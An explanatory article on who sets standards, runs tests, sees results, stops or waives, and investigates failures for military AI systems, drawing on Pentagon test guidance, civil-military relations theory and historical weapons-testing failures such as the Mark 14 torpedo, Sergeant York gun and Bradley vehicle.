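# Who controls the safety testing of military AI: civilian leaders, armed services and suppliers in the United States, Israel and India

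## What does it mean to control the safety testing of a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone video, guide munitions, plan operations and draft reports. Before a unit relies on such a system, someone has to decide how often it may be wrong, someone has to test it, and someone has to accept the remaining risk. Safety assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

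In a democracy, "civilian control" means that the armed forces answer to elected leaders and the officials those leaders appoint. But ministers rarely test anything themselves. The armed services usually run the trials, and each has its own budget and equipment programmes to look after. Companies build the systems and tend to know most about them. Lawyers, auditors and legislators depend on whatever evidence reaches them. Control over safety testing is therefore a set of decisions, and the United States, Israel and India need not assign those decisions to the same people.

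### The kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the weapons-autonomy policy of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025), and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats it. An early example is Israel's Harpy, a drone dating from the late 1980s that loiters over an area, homes in on a radar and crashes into it.

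A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions, and a person gives final approval. Project Maven, which the US military uses for command and targeting, is one example.

Companies train general-purpose models outside the military, on large amounts of text or images and for many uses, and someone then adapts them for military use. Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of Meta's Llama language model, is meant for command, targeting and report-writing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama as a demonstration and Maven as a system in service.

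The categories of military AI overlap. A language model can be part of a decision-support system, and some munitions can switch between waiting for approval and attacking without it. Autonomy is also distinct from AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the Harpy is autonomous but fairly predictable, because its tracking functions are simple. Testing is harder with machine learning, where the model derives its procedure from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes rule-based AI, by contrast, as "just software" for testing purposes.

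A military AI system's classification affects which rules apply to it. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover a tool that ranks targets for a human, even if the tool's errors could kill as many people as a drone's.

### From requirement to investigation

Suppose an air force wants a model that scans drone video and marks military trucks for an operator, who decides whether to recommend a strike. The American process is the easiest to follow because the Pentagon publishes its test rules.

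Safety testing begins with a requirement, in which officials state what the system must do, where, and how well. A requirement such as "Recognise military vehicles reliably" is too vague to test. Testers could measure performance against "Mark a civilian vehicle as military in fewer than one encounter in 100, by day, over farmland", but that wouldn't cover night or desert. The US replaced its process for setting such requirements in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff.

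The contractor and the government next conduct developmental tests to improve the design before production. Before full-rate production, the government also conducts operational tests to check whether the system works under realistic conditions. These definitions come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office that serves Congress. The armed services' own test organisations carry out much of the testing. One Pentagon office oversees developmental testing, and another, under the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing.

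For AI, the important difference between the two stages is the data. Developers train the model on one set of examples, tune it on another and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also requires operational testers to hold back an independent set that shares no examples with the others and that the developers never receive. Testers keep this set secret because developers can fit a model to familiar material, perhaps without meaning to, and so raise its score on that material.

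US policy also requires a legal review of new systems, and the law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. An average accuracy score is little help to a lawyer considering that convoy. The lawyer needs results from thousands of ambiguous scenes, which do not exist if the testers filmed only painted army trucks. Callahan works for Scale AI, which could gain from a larger market for AI evaluation, but the legal review does depend on earlier testing choices.

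An authorised official then decides whether to field the system, which means giving it to units for real use. The official may also grant a waiver, which allows a required check to be skipped. Monitoring follows fielding. The manual calls for alerts, ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version, and timely detection of drift, which occurs when the data a model receives comes to differ from the data it learned from. Testing has to continue at this stage because many of the worst failures are so rare that trials before fielding are unlikely to catch them.

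Finally, when something goes wrong, someone has to find out why. The model may have mislabelled a truck, the operator may have misread the screen, or a commander may have used the system in untested conditions. Investigators need the logs, the exact model version and the old test records to determine the cause. The manual's procedures do not specify who investigates a harmful failure.

### Five powers

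Five powers follow from these stages. They are an analyst's checklist for comparing countries, and no Pentagon rule divides the work exactly this way.

| Power | What its holder decides about the truck model |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | What counts as a failure, how many are tolerable, and in which conditions |
| Running the tests | Which scenes the model faces, with which operators, how many times |
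| Seeing the results | Whether the summary matches the full record, failed runs included |
| Stopping or waiving | Whether units get the model, keep it after a bad report, or get it with a check left out |
| Investigating failures | Whether a wrong strike came from the model, the operator or the way a commander used them |

Different bodies can hold these powers because each power has different requirements. Setting a standard takes the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. Running tests takes ranges, data and engineers, which a minister's office does not have. A stop order needs legal force, and an investigator needs some independence from the people who approved the system. A government can easily keep the power to set standards but lose the power to issue stop orders. Theories of civilian control treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person who delegates a task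 usually knows less about it than the person who carries it out.

When a military buys AI from a supplier, its access to test evidence depends heavily on the contract. The Pentagon's AI guidebook says the contract must secure government testers' access to the developer's data and their part in its tests. A procurement officer may therefore decide who sees the results years before any testing takes place. The public has even less access. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of military AI, complains that only the providers know how some targeting systems performed in evaluation. It gives no evidence that the armies using these systems also lack the results, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

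### How many clean trials are enough?

Go back to the truck model. Let a trial be one encounter with a new vehicle, and let a failure be a civilian vehicle that the model marks as military. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

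For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 trials in total.

The formula looks neutral, but almost everything that decides the outcome comes from outside it.

Tightening the threshold for acceptable risk from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of trials by ten, and no calculation can determine which figure is right. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide through its institutions whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West charge that AI companies and "AI safety"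 organisations have taken over that decision. They also note that the Pentagon already has a system-safety standard with thresholds for acceptable risk, so their complaint is really that large AI models are escaping limits that apply to other equipment.

They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in ways that people do not. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook, however, includes human performance standards among its methods. This disagreement can change whether a system passes. If analysts mislabel 4% of civilian trucks and the model mislabels 2%, the model passes a "better than a human" standard but fails one that allows at most 1%.

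Test conditions matter even more. Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 encounters in clear air and once in 20 in dust, and must complete 300 trials without an error to pass. If every trial takes place in clear air, the model passes about 74% of the time. If 30 of the 300 trials take place in dust, the same model passes about 16% of the time, and if half do, it passes about once in 2,500 attempts.

Control of testing also includes setting the rule on repeat attempts. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A developer who may try fourteen times, with small changes in between, has a better than even chance of producing at least one clean run, and an official who sees only that run will be misled. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the same test nearly four times in five, so a service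 that complains the test is unfair may be right.

An update raises the question again because the earlier trials tested a different model. Repeating all 300 trials after each weekly update would take 15,600 trials a year. A check of 30 trials is much quicker, but on its own, even without a failure, it supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Whoever decides which updates need the full test also decides how much of the original evidence still counts. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 gives DOT&E part of that decision.

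### Why AI strains the process

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet. Three hundred frames from one drone flight do not count as 300 independent trials. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action can combine in billions to trillions of ways. The rule would still work with that many combinations if testers could sample them, as pollsters sample large populations. But nobody can sample the conditions of a future war, and the enemy will try to make them different from those in the test.

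Conventional test design samples selected conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. That assumption often fails for machine learning. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes models whose output flips after a tiny change in input, and whose areas of poor performance are scattered through the range of conditions instead of concentrated at its edges. Testers then need to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to deliberately search for failures when testing the worst case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that engineers who train a model on many landscapes but keep adjusting it to trials in temperate Europe may make it worse elsewhere, and not find out until it is used there.

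Updates come much faster than they used to. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects them "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He suggests letting qualified people test updates inside fighting units during a war. That might be the only way to keep up, but it would give much of the testing, and probably the decision whether to retest, to the people who most urgently want the new version. Pentagon policy is moving in the same direction. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* reports that the January 2026 AI strategy aims to shorten timelines and remove internal approval barriers.

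The Pentagon's written guidance on buying software does not yet fully cover AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical ordinary software programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The core guidance covered iterative delivery and general cybersecurity well, but it covered training data, tracing model versions, drift and the events that should trigger retraining poorly or not at all. Supplementary documents filled only some of the gaps. Lugo and Davis studied rules and not real programmes, so some offices may well do better than the rules require, though they are working out how to do so themselves.

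The operator is part of the system too. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a dogfighting AI that beat a human pilot in a simulator. When DARPA moved it into a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, the tests kept stopping. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as saying that pilots often switched the AI off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation. A score for the software alone would not have shown this. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not track operational performance. Under the 2024 manual, testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something else.

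A case in the autonomy guidebook suggests that standard checks can miss many safety problems in a military AI system. After an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, experts examined how its people, software and procedures worked together. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine. Their work led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

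General-purpose models are the hardest to test. In February 2025 the Pentagon described testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", and the operational-test manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until methods mature. People can agree on what a wrong answer from the truck model looks like, but there is no obvious unit of failure for a language model that recommends how to attack a headquarters near a school. Callahan proposes scoring whether such a model offers less harmful alternatives, and describes a benchmark by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which prominent language models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. The AI Now Institute, which wants a moratorium on military AI, agrees with this supplier on one point, that an evaluation has to address a particular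 use. The formula can't be applied until someone with authority names that use and says what would count as failing at it.

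## What do theories of civilian control predict about safety?

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about which military decisions elected leaders should make and which they should leave to officers. Their theories mostly concern war plans, budgets and coups, so their predictions about AI testing are indirect. Some theories imply that ministers should stay out of testing, and others that ministers should ask far more questions about it.

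### Autonomy or interrogation

Samuel Huntington set the terms of the debate in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by distinguishing two kinds of civilian control. Under subjective control, civilians maximise their own power over the officers. Civilians rarely agree among themselves, so Huntington thought that in practice this meant control by one party, class or branch of government. Under objective control, civilians leave some decisions to officers' professional judgement, and in return the officers stay out of politics and serve whatever government is in office. Officers earn this autonomy through their expertise in what Huntington called the management of violence.

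On this view, civilians should decide what an AI system is for and leave the trials to military officers. The theory makes the testable prediction that, among comparable systems, those with test plans written by officers without political interference will fail less often in service than those with test plans shaped by political appointees.

Huntington's dividing line is hard to find in practice, though. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn summarise him in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers. In their summary, officers decide matters of weapons, operations and tactics, but civilians decide which weapons to buy. A pass mark for the truck model involves both kinds of decision, since it determines whether the government buys the model and how units may use it. Officers can also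 know how to fight without knowing why a neural network fails in dust. If the people who do know work for the supplier, professional autonomy leaves officers with a judgement they may be unable to make.

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, calls this division of labour the "normal theory" and thinks that the best war leaders ignored it. *Supreme Command in the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2002) describes an "unequal dialogue" in which civilians and officers disagree bluntly in private and the civilians have the last word. Great leaders questioned their generals relentlessly but seldom overruled them.

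One of Cohen's examples resembles setting a safety threshold. In the Second World War, Churchill had to preside over a decision about whether to speed up Atlantic convoys by two knots. Faster convoys were safer for the ships in them, but they excluded slower ships, which then ran a greater risk. Calculating the risks was a naval task, but Cohen argues that deciding what risk was acceptable was political because Britain's survival depended on the cargo. He says that decisions about which weapons to use and how much collateral damage to inflict are political too.

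Cohen also distinguishes close involvement from useful involvement. Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, picked targets in North Vietnam but never questioned the assumptions behind the army's search-and-destroy operations. A minister could approve every strike that an AI system proposes without asking whether anyone had tested the system in dust. Cohen's theory therefore predicts that leaders will uncover more faults before fielding by asking about test conditions than by personally approving individual systems or strikes.

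The evidence for the theory is selective. According to the Claremont Review of Books, *Supreme Command* rests on studies of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, all of whom led their countries to victory. These four cases can't show how often an ordinary minister's probing makes matters worse. Cohen also cites failures that he blames on too little probing, including Vietnam, which strengthens the evidence a little.

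AI may also make military advice harder for civilians to overrule. Echevarria (2020) argues in *The New Unequal Dialogue* that it will, because AI analysis of wars, simulations and exercises will make the advice more accurate. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the figure. Echevarria thinks an estimate backed by a well-regarded predictive system would have been much harder to dismiss. Civilian leaders would keep the legal right to decide but would tend to defer to the military. They could buy their own analysis, but that would add a company to the conversation.

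The article is speculative, as Echevarria acknowledges. Its closest thing to performance data comes from West Point's football team, which uses analytics to decide when to gamble on a fourth down and converted 85.7% of its attempts in 2018 and 66.7% in 2019. Those figures do not show whether the team gambled at the right times. The argument also assumes that the system deserves its authority, which testing is supposed to establish. A minister who can see the system's error rate in comparable cases still has a basis for asking probing questions. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) raises a related concern about commanders, who increasingly choose among options that software has already filtered and ranked.

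### When does it pay to skip a test?

Huntington relied on professional ethics to keep officers obedient, whereas Feaver (2003), in *Armed Servants*, relies on incentives. He treats civilians as principals and the armed forces as their agents, and argues that whether officers obey depends partly on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. An officer who does what the civilians asked is "working", and one who follows the military's own preferences instead is "shirking". Shirking includes foot-dragging and leaks to the press as well as open disobedience, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. Civilians choose how intrusively to monitor, and they monitor less when monitoring takes more resources.

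A simplified version of the model fits a single test. Suppose that civilians require a month of desert trials for the truck model. Let *b* be what the service gains by skipping them, which includes time, money and the chance to avoid bad news. Let *p* be the probability that civilians find out, and *c* the penalty if they do. The service skips the trials when

*b* > *p* × *c*

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 40, the break-even point is *p* = 10/40 = 0.25. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected penalty is 12 and the service runs the trials, but at 0.2 the penalty falls to 8 and the service skips them.

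For military AI, *p* is probably low, because an overseer has to gain access to the test record, understand it, and recognise that something is missing. Secrecy limits access, because few people hold the right clearances. Expertise is scarce, so a legislator's staff may include nobody who can understand a machine-learning evaluation. Missing tests are hard to recognise because nobody can tell from inspecting a finished neural network which conditions its developers left out of the trials. Suppose the probabilities of the three steps are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, each conditional on the step before. Although each is at least 0.5, their product is only 0.24, which is low enough that the service skips the trials.

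Civilians might also learn of a skipped test from a later failure. When a gun jams in the snow, investigators soon ask about its cold-weather trials, but it is much harder to trace an AI system's mislabelling of a truck to a missing desert trial. CNAS (2026) expects that people will be unable to supervise everything AI systems do as forces hand over more tasks. If so, some errors will go unnoticed.

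Better monitoring technology would have the opposite effect. Coletta and Feaver argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (2006) that as civilians become able to watch operations more closely, officers who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain more over the resources civilians commit. Applied to testing, this suggests that tamper-proof logs of every trial could raise *p* cheaply, and that the services would then ask for more money and time in exchange for full compliance, which might be a good bargain for safety. But the services also have some influence over *p*. Mara Karlin, a scholar and former Pentagon official who interviewed dozens of generals and admirals for *The Inheritance* (2022), lists military efforts to minimise civilian oversight among the signs of a crisis in American civilian control.

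The penalty is just as uncertain. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two generals who clearly defied their presidents. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after helping to defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. If civilians punish only one detected offence in five, a penalty of 40 averages 8 per detected offence, and the service skips the test even when it is certain to be caught.

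The inequality also omits the loss to the service if the untested system fails, *h*. With this loss included, the service skips the test only when *b* > *pc* + *h*. An unreliable autopilot may destroy the service's own aircraft. If *h* is 12, the service runs the test even if nobody is watching. An AI model that mistakes foreign civilians' trucks for military ones does much less harm to the service. If *h* is 1, the service tests only if the chance of detection is at least 0.225. Armed forces have moral, legal and strategic reasons to avoid killing civilians, so *h* is not zero in such cases. But the extended model implies that, without outside monitoring, services will test more thoroughly for failures that endanger their own people than for failures that endanger others. Researchers could check this prediction against test records.

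Some officers will test properly regardless of their incentives. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds each service's culture to Feaver's framework, so two services under the same monitoring may behave differently.

Deterrence does not work on software. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats an AI system used by a public body as the agent. The system has no intentions, but biased data or a badly specified objective can make its outputs diverge from the principal's goals. The analogy holds for the information problem but not for the penalty, *c*. A government can threaten an officer or a company with *c*, but a deployed model's behaviour does not depend on what happens to anyone's career. Officials can control the model itself only by testing it, redesigning it or restricting its use.

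### When the service has two masters

Feaver's basic model has one civilian principal. The United States has at least two, because the president commands the armed forces while Congress funds them and writes the laws that govern them. In *Political Institutions and Military Change*, Avant (1994) examines the effect of this division by comparing the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War and the Malayan Emergency. The British adapted more readily to these unfamiliar wars, which Avant attributes to political institutions. A British cabinet could usually agree on what it wanted and reward officers who provided it. American officers could resist a president's demands for change and still expect support in Congress.

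A second principal makes skipped tests more likely to be discovered but can make punishment less likely. Suppose the president's appointees and a congressional committee each have a 15% chance of discovering the missing desert trials, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. That is above the break-even point of 0.25, which neither would reach alone, so the service runs the trials. But if the service has a friend on the committee, the two overseers may not agree on a punishment. If they agree only half the time, the average penalty falls from 40 to 20. The expected penalty is then about 5.6, below the 10 needed to deter the service, and it skips the trials.

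Avant's theory suggests that a divided government will produce more reports of inadequate testing, but that fewer of those reports will lead anyone to stop a system. A united cabinet should be quicker to enforce a standard it cares about. If it does not care, there may be nobody else with the power to object. These predictions are inferences from Avant's theory, not her findings, because her evidence concerns changes in army doctrine, which are slower and more public than a missing trial.

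Private suppliers add another layer of delegation. Kruck and Johansen (2025), in *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation*, argue that a state must give up some control over private experts to get the benefit of their skills, and that technological change and competition with other states affect how much it gives up. Their evidence is a history of the US government's relations with corporate experts on autonomous weapons. In Feaver's terms, the armed service is now a principal as well as an agent. If the service has a 60% chance of noticing that a company skipped a test, and a 40% chance of telling the minister once it has noticed, the minister has a 24% chance of finding out through that route.

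### What if civilians are the ones in a hurry?

The skipping calculation assumes that civilians want the test and the service would like to avoid it. Nothing in democratic theory guarantees this. Suppose instead that political leaders want the truck model in the field by spring and will accept 30 trials without a failure, while the officers who will have to rely on it want 300. If the two sides bargain, and the civilians' wishes carry a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the required number of trials is roughly

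*n* = 30*w* + 300(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, the requirement is 165 clean trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.8%. If civilian control strengthens until *w* = 0.9, the requirement falls to 57 trials, which support only a claim that the rate is below about 5.3%. If the two sides' preferences were swapped, stronger civilian control would raise the standard by the same mechanism. How much authority civilians have determines whose standard prevails, but predicting how strict that standard will be also requires knowing what civilians want.

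At least some senior civilians in the United States want the military to adopt AI quickly. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI and has called for its rapid adoption across the workforce. The January 2026 AI strategy, which aims to remove approval barriers, is consistent with that. This evidence doesn't show that officers want more testing. Jack Shanahan wants qualified people to test updates inside fighting units, but he is a retired general.

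Officers who have doubts about military AI may not act on them. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they may endorse these technologies without trusting them. Survey answers about hypothetical systems are weak evidence about real fielding decisions, but they count against the assumption that officers' caution will restrain a hasty minister.

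When civilians want to move quickly, a colonel who quietly adds a month of trials against instructions is "shirking" in Feaver's terms, while one who drops a month of trials on request is "working". The conditions that lower *p* also protect the colonel who adds trials, since a minister who cannot read the test schedule will not notice the extra month. In this case, more transparency would make the armed forces more obedient but the system less safe.

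Most democratic theorists would still say that the minister should prevail. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's view that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge." Feaver and Kohn say more bluntly that civilians "have a right to be wrong", because voters can remove them but not a general. The democratic legitimacy of a decision is therefore separate from its safety. An elected government can lawfully accept a dangerous error rate that an unaccountable officer might reject.

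The right to be wrong has limits, however. Feaver and Kohn object to officers who hide options or information from civilians. A government that approves a system with a 5% failure rate because someone told it the rate was 1% has not really chosen to accept the higher risk, so civilians need honest test results to have legitimate control over the standard. The electoral argument is also weaker when the people at risk cannot vote. Citizens can punish a government whose faulty drones kill their own soldiers, but drivers in a foreign convoy depend on the law of armed conflict and on what voters in another country care about.

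### Near misses that go unreported

Scott Sagan doubted that an armed service knows its own safety record. All these theories assume that it does and that it only has to decide whether to share it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined accidents and close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had strong reasons to be careful. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the base's fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. A wiring error made the connected alarm at Volk Field, Wisconsin, give the signal for war instead. Pilots were heading for nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them.

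Sagan argued that organisations learn less from near misses than they should, partly because the people who could report them would often take the blame. Secrecy keeps the reports from outsiders, and a near miss is easy to reinterpret as proof that the safeguards worked. Losses compound at each level of command. If a unit has 20 near misses with a targeting model and each of three levels passes on half the reports it receives, two or three reach the minister.

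Sagan was arguing against high-reliability theory, which Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin developed at Berkeley from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that some organisations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. Their leaders put safety first, crews train constantly and check one another, and junior people can halt an operation. In an often-retold case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

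The aircraft carrier is good evidence that armed forces can reward bad news, so under-reporting isn't inevitable. But carrier crews launch and recover aircraft many times a day, and everyone on deck can see a crash. A unit that uses a model to identify trucks hundreds of kilometres away may never learn which of its strikes hit civilians. High-reliability practices should therefore work better for an autonomous aircraft on a test range than for a targeting tool in a war. AI may also make under-reporting worse, because an operator who accepts a wrong label doesn't know there is a near miss to report. A research project at the Australian National University on AI in decisions to go to war lists people's tendency to accept a computer's output without question among its main concerns, along with the worsening of existing organisational faults.

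Sagan's argument also complicates the remedy Feaver's model suggests. Raising *c* deters a service from skipping tests, but if the same penalty falls on anyone whose system performs badly, people will hide failures and *p* will drop. Civil aviation addresses this problem by protecting many people who promptly report their own mistakes, while still punishing deliberate violations. A defence ministry could likewise penalise missing trials and altered logs but protect officers who report failed runs. If Sagan is right, reports of near misses should rise when such a rule takes effect, even if the system is no more dangerous than before.

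## What do earlier weapons show about who should run the tests?

Arguments about who should test weapons are much older than military AI. In the Second World War the US Navy let one organisation design and test its main submarine torpedo, and the fleet was at war for 21 months before it had a reliable one. Later disputes over an anti-aircraft gun, an infantry vehicle, nuclear weapons and an air-defence missile involved other ways of dividing the work, so they help to show which divisions matter.

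### A torpedo that ran too deep

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of the newer American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and the bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed and tested it. The bureau also received the test results, decided what went to the fleet and investigated complaints, so in practice it held all five powers.

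The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew set it, and often passed under the target. Newport missed this because the instrument that recorded depth had the same flaw as the mechanism that controlled it. Both relied on water pressure and sat where the pressure gave a false reading, so their readings matched. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets to check the depth directly, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's official wartime history. Nets drift in a current, and the testers discounted the net results when they differed from the recorded depths.

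Cost-cutting and secrecy made the tests worse. Practice torpedoes carried a buoyant head so that crews could recover them, while the bureau increased the explosive in the real warhead from 507 to 668 pounds. In fleet exercises, crews aimed beneath the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody asked how far beneath it the torpedoes ran. The torpedo's magnetic exploder, designed to go off under a ship's keel, sank a hulk in a test in May 1926. Newport never ran another destructive test of the exploder before the war, and the bureau hid its existence from the fleet until 1941.

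The Navy had warnings that its torpedoes were faulty. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads from hitting the seabed 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands, according to the Naval Submarine League.

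According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the bureau at first blamed the captains when they began to report misses in wartime. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, ran his own test. His crews fired at moored fishing nets and found an average error of 11 feet. The bureau objected that they had trimmed the torpedoes wrongly, so Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) takes this exchange from a television documentary, but the official history confirms that net firings that summer settled the question. The bureau announced a 10-foot error on 1 August.

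Correcting the depth exposed other faults. The magnetic exploder often fired early, and on 24 July 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines and destroyers to disable it. The same day the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. Tests at Pearl Harbor and others by the bureau showed that a square hit could jam the firing pin. Newport had seen this problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until engineers made the torpedo faster.

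The bureau wrote the official history itself, so the history's admissions carry more weight than its excuses. One excuse is fair, though, because the fleet's reports did conflict. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Crews believed that about 10% of their shots exploded early, while the bureau estimated at most 2%. Even an impartial analyst would have struggled with those figures. Controlled tests resolved the dispute, but the weapon's users had to start them. Admiral William Blandy, the bureau's chief, then ruled that the navy would adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

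### An anti-aircraft gun and an infantry vehicle

By the late 1970s the army had test agencies separate from its programme offices, but a programme's schedule could still limit what they tested. GAO's *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979) attributed inadequate testing to expense, difficulty and time, and to the belief that bad results might endanger a programme.

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed gun meant to protect ground forces from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion, and to save time by testing less before production. It limited early oversight to a few officials and tied its purchase options to calendar dates instead of test results. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate about a durability test that was meant to cover 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. The testers fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun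 broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles. In its summary for Congress, the army reported only that there had been fewer events than planned.

Senator William Roth held hearings on operational testing in June 1983. He argued in his opening statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), that a weapon "creates a momentum of its own" because contractors, officers and Pentagon civilians all have a stake in its progress. A minister's civilian appointee can therefore be as attached to a programme as an officer. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, that September. In *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), Pryor, one of the law's sponsors, compared the previous arrangement to students grading their own exams.

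The Sergeant York gun was an early test of the new office. In September 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, deferred further production until he had better test results. The following year the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the army tested. The army concluded from the operational tests that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. DOT&E assessed the same tests and found the gun ineffective in its mission, unsuitable for combat and only marginally better than other available weapons. Weinberger accepted DOT&E's view and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the army had received 64 guns. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that the contractor's unusually generous warranty covered the specifications, which the gun had to meet under controlled conditions, but not its performance in realistic ones.

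The army tested the Bradley, a vehicle that carries infantry, by firing anti-armour weapons at it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who monitored the tests for the Pentagon, disagreed with the army over where to aim. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the army's test conditions had made the vehicle look less vulnerable. It also reported Burton's finding that the army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. Burton wanted shots under simulated combat conditions as well. An army spokesman replied in Stars and Stripes (1986) that the army already knew the vehicle would blow up if someone fired at it randomly.

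The army had some reason to choose its shots, because doing so is an efficient way to learn how a particular hit does its damage. But only representative shots can show how often a hit will kill the crew. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) concluded that testers could not agree on how to choose shots until someone decided whether efficiency or lack of bias mattered more. Worst-case tests of an AI model likewise show how the model can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes average-case tests.

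In 1986 the army suspended the second phase of the Bradley tests during a dispute with the Pentagon, GAO reported that November. Congress then wrote such tests into law. Under the text in the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation*, a major system that protects its users could not go beyond low-rate production until testers had fired realistic munitions at it with its fuel and ammunition aboard. The defence secretary could waive this only by certifying to Congress, early in development, that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The law also barred contractors' employees from helping to conduct operational tests of their employer's system. By 1990 the army's changes to the Bradley included extra armour, protective turret liners and new arrangements for storing fuel and ammunition, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990).

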